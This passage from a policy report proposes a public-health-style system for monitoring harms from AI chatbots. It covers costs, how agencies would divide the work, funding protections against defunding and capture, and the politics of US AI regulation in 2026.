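Dixon and Frase offer a sensible compromise, which they call a federated system. One authority would set a minimum record that every agency must use, and each agency could add fields for its own needs. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, proposes that the government's technology department start with the most urgent gap in reporting and eventually collect the reports of every regulator. Several agencies can share the work of surveillance, provided they use a common record and someone has the right to see all the records together. Without that right, 12 reports about the same model could stay split among three agencies.

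### Cost, duplicates and trivial reports

Croxton and colleagues estimate that their hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it weighs new safety rules. By that measure, preventing two deaths a year would justify even the higher cost.

The estimate covers only a voluntary hub that waits for reports. Active surveillance would also need nurses to ask questions, coroners to check phones and reviewers to read conversations. Review would be fairly cheap, since the 2,875 hours in the earlier hospital example would cost about $290,000 at $100 an hour. Paying hospitals to take part would probably cost much more, and nobody has published an estimate for AI. It therefore makes sense to start small, as Stanford HAI advises.

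Reporting one event to five agencies on five forms is a burden for a company, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that fragmented processes lead to reporting fatigue. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this by taking a single report of an event, such as a chemical spill or a railway accident, and sending it to the right agencies. An AI harm surveillance system could do the same.

Two reports of the same event from different people are useful, though. In the FAA's database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% filed by others. Capture-recapture estimates also need such overlaps.

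The objection about trivial reports is more serious. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A national office that investigated every complaint about a rude chatbot would soon miss reports of deaths. The narrow reporting duty that Gailmard and colleagues favour would help. Companies could also handle minor complaints themselves, and local agencies could pass on only cases that are severe or that others could learn from.

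Companies will receive most complaints first, whoever runs the surveillance system. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported a problem with a product, 81% had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. A public web form would therefore miss most AI complaints unless companies also had to forward the serious ones.

### Dividing the work

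Collection, analysis, investigation and enforcement don't have to be the job of one body. In the United States, a workable division might look like this:

| Function | Who could do it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Health departments, existing regulators and a neutral channel for AI company employees | A shared record and a duty on companies to report counts and usage |
| Analysis | One statistical team in a health agency, perhaps with a university | The right to see every record, but no power to punish |
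| Investigation | An independent board | Power to demand logs and question staff about a few serious events |
| Enforcement | Regulators, attorneys general and courts | Published findings and their own evidence |

A health agency is the better choice for analysis because the cases are injured people and the methods are epidemiological. Bringing AI specialists into a health agency would be easier than giving NIST access to hospital records. CISA or NIST would be better for security incidents, where often nobody is hurt.

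The body that demands company data would need some way to punish refusals, such as fines. A legislature could limit the fines to missing or false reports, so that a company would never be worse off for reporting a case than for hiding it. The body would still publish the number of cases for each product and version, so a company could not use the reporting system to keep a bad safety record secret.

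In the Larkwell case, the hospital would report the overdose, and the company would report the app's version and number of users. The analysts might notice similar cases after the same update and ask the board to investigate. The engineer could explain the delayed fix to the board in confidence. The girl's family could not use that explanation in court, but they could still sue Larkwell and demand the conversation log, the update history and the tester's original message.

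## How could the system be protected from defunding and capture?

Congress has cut funding for American public-health surveillance, the health secretary has cut its staff, and the firms whose products it tracks have made it less open. A safeguard against one of these threats may not protect against another, and several well-known safeguards had failed by the end of 2026.

### Who pays

An annual budget gives elected politicians regular control over an agency. It also gives the agency's opponents a yearly chance to cut its funding or attach a condition like the Dickey Amendment.

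Congress tried to protect the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supported local radio and television, by approving its money two years ahead. In July 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion of that money, and the corporation began to close the next month. Multi-year funding can carry an organisation through a late budget or a government shutdown, but a majority in Congress can still cancel it.

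The FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992, and fees now supply nearly half of its budget. The law authorizing the drug fees expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates each renewal with the companies, which have used the talks to get faster reviews. Riders can also restrict fee money, because the FDA can spend it only as the annual budget laws allow, and Congress can word a rider to cover money from "any other Act".

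The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau avoids Congress's annual funding vote by drawing its money from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In 2025, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half, and the bureau's acting director requested no money for one quarter.

A fee would still suit AI surveillance well. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 243 million Americans were using a chatbot each week by December 2025. With that many users, a $25 million system would cost about 10 cents per user per year. Companies would have to declare their user numbers to calculate the fee, which would give analysts the denominator they lack. The law should set the rate and make every large provider pay, so that no company can threaten to withdraw.

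An endowment is the hardest source of funding to cut. When American states settled their lawsuits against the big tobacco companies in 1998, part of the money went to create an anti-smoking foundation, now called Truth Initiative, which built up an endowment. Providing $25 million a year at a 4% withdrawal rate would require an endowment of $625 million. The settlement also forbade the foundation to vilify the companies, and one of them spent years arguing in court that the foundation's advertisements did so. The foundation won in 2006, but AI companies would probably ask for similar terms. An endowed charity would also have no power to demand records.

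### Duties, dates and staff

A law can require an agency to publish specific figures by a set date. American law has required a national climate assessment at least every four years since 1990. When the Bush administration missed the deadline, environmental groups sued, a judge ordered the government to produce the report, and it came out in 2008. But in April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the several hundred people writing the next edition long before it was due, so there was no missed deadline to sue over.

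A staffing minimum is a more direct answer to the layoffs at the CDC's injury centre, which lost staff even though its budget survived. Congress has told the health department to keep enough staff but has not set a number. A specific minimum can also go unmet. In the 2010s Congress required the Border Patrol to keep at least 21,370 agents, but by 2016 it had fewer than 20,000, partly because it could not recruit enough.

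The kind of staff also matters. Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science* reports that the CDC's workforce was 26.7% smaller in February 2026 than in September 2024. The number of career executives fell by 42.9% from December 2024, while the number of political appointees rose to six times its historical average. A staffing law for AI surveillance should therefore name specific jobs, such as coders and statisticians. If those posts stay empty for six months, the law could send the money to a university or a group of states to do the work.

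### Protecting the people who publish the figures

Fixed terms are meant to let officials publish bad news without losing their jobs. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but the law lets a president end it early, so Trump could fire Erika McEntarfer the day the jobs figures came out. The law gave members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) stronger protection, allowing a president to remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired three of them anyway, and in July 2025 the Supreme Court let the firings stand while their lawsuit continued.

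Requiring presidents to give reasons for removing officials has not worked much better. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates a department from inside. In January 2025 Trump removed more than a dozen without providing either. A judge found this unlawful but did not reinstate them.

A limit on dismissal also doesn't help if nobody holds the post. From the start of 2025 to early August 2026, the CDC had a permanent director for only a few weeks, according to the Partnership for Public Service.

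Official statistics have extra rules. American agencies must announce the dates of major economic figures in advance, which makes it hard to delay an embarrassing number quietly, and other officials may not comment before the release. Breaking these rules carries little penalty, though. In June 2018 Trump hinted on Twitter at good jobs figures about an hour before they came out. A law he signed in 2019 set out principles for federal evidence and statistics. Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* argues that his administration is now weakening the agencies the law was meant to strengthen. The centre campaigns against the administration's welfare cuts, so it is not a neutral source, but the firings and the cancelled hunger report are public facts.

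### Publish, copy and count twice

Publication by default means the agency releases its figures unless someone gives a written reason to withhold them, as CPSC does with consumers' reports on SaferProducts.gov. The AI agency should also have to publish how many reports it is withholding. A similar rule for the FDA would have shown surgeons that its public database lacked most of the reports about staplers.

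Independent copies protect data that an agency has already published, but they can't replace new collection. After federal health pages went offline in early 2025, libraries and volunteers saved what they could, and a Harvard law library released copies of more than 311,000 federal data sets. Anyone can still study the injuries that the CDC and CPSC recorded jointly until 2025, but nobody recorded the cases from 2026. Records of chatbot harm would contain private conversations, so a trusted holder, such as a university or another state's health department, would have to keep the full copy under the same privacy rules.

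If several bodies collect the same data independently, new data keep coming when one of them is captured. In 2007 Argentina's government took over the national statistics office, which then reported inflation of around 10% a year. Some provinces kept publishing their own price indices, which showed inflation roughly twice as high. When the government fined private economists for publishing their estimates, opposition members of Congress released an average of those estimates under parliamentary immunity. The official figures stayed wrong for years, but few economists believed them.

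American funding of firearm research is a weaker example of this. The National Institute of Justice kept funding gun research after the CDC stopped, but it favoured different questions. Lin and colleagues found that about 7% of the papers it funded (only four papers) dealt with mass shootings, compared with 1% (only five) of those funded by health agencies. A second funder keeps research going but may not support the work that the first one dropped. For AI, several countries using the same minimum record would be a better backup, because the same models are sold in all of them.

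### Conflicts of interest and outside audit

American law bars former federal officials for life from representing anyone else to the government on specific cases they handled, but it does not stop them from taking a job with the company concerned. A surveillance body could go further by banning staff from holding shares in AI companies, publishing every adviser's income from companies and campaign groups, and keeping people out of decisions about a recent employer.

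Outside audits work best against bad definitions. In 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its quality mark from the police's crime figures for England and Wales because it could not trust how officers recorded offences. Police inspectors then found that about one in five crimes reported to the police had gone unrecorded. Auditors could likewise test surveillance of AI harms by giving reviewers in different places the same 200 case files every year and publishing how often they agreed.

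An audit can also protect a sound result. In the 1990s American industries attacked a Harvard study that linked fine soot to early deaths. The Health Effects Institute, which car makers and the federal environment agency fund about equally, got access to the raw data and had new analysts repeat the work. In 2000 they confirmed the main findings. Industry money did less damage than one might expect, probably because neither funder could choose the result and both needed one the other would accept.

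### Which safeguards work against which threats

In the table, "exposes" means that outsiders would find out about the damage but could not necessarily stop it. The ratings are rough judgements based on the cases above.

| Safeguard | Rider or budget cut | Layoffs with the budget intact | Pressure on the director | Secrecy for firms | Slanted case definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year funding | Delays | No | No | No | No |
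| Industry fee | Partly | No | No | May worsen it | May worsen them |
| Endowment outside government | Mostly stops | Mostly stops | Partly | No | No |
| Publication dates in law | No | Exposes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Minimum staffing by job | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Fixed term and limits on dismissal | No | No | Partly, if courts enforce them | No | No |
| Rules for official statistics | No | No | Exposes | No | Partly |
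| Publication by default | No | Exposes | Partly | Mostly stops | Exposes |
| Independent copies | Saves old data | Saves old data | Exposes altered figures | No | Allows recounts |
| Parallel collection | Partly | Partly | Exposes | Partly | Exposes |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Outside audit | No | Exposes | Exposes | Partly | Mostly stops |

None of these safeguards can stop a president and a majority in Congress who agree to repeal the whole system. They also work slowly against an executive that ignores the law, since a court may take a year to rule, and by then the staff will have found other jobs. Nor do they reliably prevent self-censorship, because auditors cannot review studies that nobody proposed. The CDC's leaders, for example, dropped gun research that the Dickey Amendment did not forbid.

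If a legislature could adopt only a few of these protections, publication by default, parallel collection and outside audit would probably be the best value, because they cost little and don't depend on one director's courage or one budget.

### Does neutrality protect a budget?

Some people conclude from the fight over the CDC's gun research that a surveillance body should publish numbers but never recommend what to do about them. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated the cost of bills since 1975 without making policy recommendations. In 2017, the House voted 309 to 116 against an attempt by some Republicans to abolish the office's budget analysis division. Both parties rely on its estimates, even if neither likes all of them. By contrast, Mark Rosenberg's remarks about changing how Americans saw guns gave the CDC's opponents an argument that the data alone would not have given them.

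The opposing view is that findings that threaten an industry or a government draw attacks no matter how carefully officials word them. In 1994 a small federal health agency published advice on back pain that found little evidence for some common operations. Spine surgeons lobbied against the agency, and the House voted to end its funding. It survived, but its budget was cut by about a fifth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published only an employment figure, with no advice, and its commissioner still lost her job.

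Neutrality seems worth having because it would help the system keep its supporters, even if it doesn't prevent opposition. But it would be a mistake to interpret neutrality so broadly that staff avoid any finding with policy consequences. The law could prevent this by defining advocacy narrowly, which the Dickey Amendment did not do. It could define advocacy as urging people to support or oppose a particular bill, rule or candidate, and state that naming a product, comparing two model versions or estimating the effect of a safeguard is not advocacy.

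Other organisations would do the campaigning and could use the data as they liked. The analysts would need managers, premises and funding separate from those of any campaigning organisation.

### Capture by firms and by campaigners

Companies could capture the system without falsifying anything. For example, they might propose a rigorous-sounding rule that a case of self-harm counts only if reviewers have read the complete conversation log. The company often holds the only complete log, so it would control how many cases were counted.

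Campaigners could push the other way and ask to count every suicide by someone who had recently used a chatbot. If half of the people who died by suicide had recently used one, this rule would produce 22,500 "AI-related" deaths in a year with 45,000 suicides, even if chatbots had harmed nobody.

A press officer could slant the figures more subtly by choosing which grades of case to report. If the system held 900 suspected, 80 probable and 20 confirmed cases, the officer could announce 20 to please the industry or 1,000 to alarm people. The law should require every release to give the figures for all the grades, and require a year's notice of any change to the case definition.

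The two kinds of capture can overlap, because companies also fund political campaigns. Molly White, who tracks political spending by technology firms, told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight over AI regulation "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". If Anthropic alone paid for a harm registry, OpenAI could reasonably suspect that the registry would scrutinize ChatGPT most closely, and Anthropic could have the same suspicion about its own products if OpenAI alone paid.

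### The politics of AI in December 2026

Two networks of political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money on elections, fought over AI regulation in the November midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation under a single national law. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

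*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts total spending at $79 million across 68 seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker and puts it at $72.3 million. Of that, the industry side spent $27.9 million, and the pro-safety and populist groups, which advocate regulation, spent $44.4 million, about 60% more. Gage also reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First. Anthropic barred its money from being used on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), but its chief executive personally gave the network $1 million.

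One primary in New York accounted for over a quarter of the total. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. The Democrats Public First backed won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, so the results seem to reflect a Democratic wave more than voters' views on AI.

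The state races matter more to anyone who hopes states will collect data. Groups funded by Meta were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates friendly to AI, including in California and Illinois, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

Attempts to override state AI laws, known as pre-emption, have continued for over a year. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were circulating language to block enforcement of these laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal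 rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, says that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may not explain the change, because the state had doubts about the law before they were filed. Still, as with the Dickey Amendment, a threat can influence officials before anyone settles what the law requires.

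The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Its definition of these incidents is close to the one in California's SB 53, so it would exclude most injuries to chatbot users. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including incident reporting.

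States could still require reports from hospitals and coroners, and the bill exempts laws that protect minors or govern companies that deploy AI. It is less clear whether a state could make a chatbot's developer report adult suicides, since most big developers also deploy their own models. The bill's sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. That is a fair aim, and surveillance does need common definitions, but Congress could set them without barring states from collecting more data.

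The main danger is federal pre-emption combined with layoffs like those of 2025. If Congress barred states from requiring reports and a later administration kept the federal office open with only two employees, companies would go on sending reports that nobody read, and states could not impose a duty of their own. The bill offers some protection, because state attorneys general could opt to receive the federal reports directly. As introduced, though, it had no clause to restore state powers if a court struck down the federal duties. Congress could add one that also applies if the federal office misses a publication date.

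A bipartisan draft in June proposed pre-empting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet but thought its pre-emption made it harmful overall. In November Trahan instead proposed a federal "floor" that would let more protective state laws stand. Democrats take over the House in January, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a stronger bill with narrower pre-emption in the first months of 2027. Trump would have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

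State protections are fragile too. In September, Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to develop AI safety plans, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He leaves office in January, and his successor can withdraw the executive order unilaterally.

### A small pool of experts

Few people understand both AI models and government, and they change jobs often. The Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues advises California on how to apply SB 53, a law that regulates Anthropic and OpenAI. According to its notes, one of its 13 writers has gone to Anthropic, two to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of AI safety work, and one to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. A member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

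None of this shows that the advice was biased, and the notes let readers judge. The state office presumably benefits from hiring someone who has studied incident reporting in detail. But someone who hopes to work for a company or funder has a reason not to offend it, and disclosure after the move comes too late to reveal that incentive.

The surveillance body would do better to train epidemiologists in AI, pay them enough to stay, and keep AI specialists in advisory roles without a vote on cases than to ban hiring anyone with industry or campaign ties. A ban would leave it with hardly anyone who could read a model's logs. Making staff wait a year before joining a company or campaign group whose cases they had reviewed would be a reasonable restriction for both sides.

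### Would voters lose control?

Protecting a public body from politicians also makes it less answerable to voters, which is a serious objection. If an agency had an endowment, a director nobody could remove, and the power to write its own definitions, it could pursue its staff's opinions for decades. A gun owner in 1994 would not have wanted the CDC's injury centre to have that freedom.

But it isn't obvious that the recent American failures made government more democratic. The elected Congress kept funding the injury centre, but the health department removed the staff who were supposed to spend the money. A staffing floor would have upheld Congress's decision. Voters also need honest figures to judge a government, so a president who can fire the person responsible for those figures has more control over voters.

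How much the system is protected from political control should depend on the task. Politicians should decide whether the system exists, how much to spend on it, which harms it covers and what to do about the results. They should have no say in whether a particular death counts or when the quarterly figures come out. A body that could fine companies would need much closer political oversight than one that only counts harms.

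Congress could also review the system at long intervals. In 2010 it created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which compares medical treatments, with about ten years of funding, much of it from a fee on health insurance. In 2019 it renewed the institute for ten more years. If voters came to think that an AI surveillance system was biased or useless, their representatives could let it lapse, but only openly and on a date known in advance.
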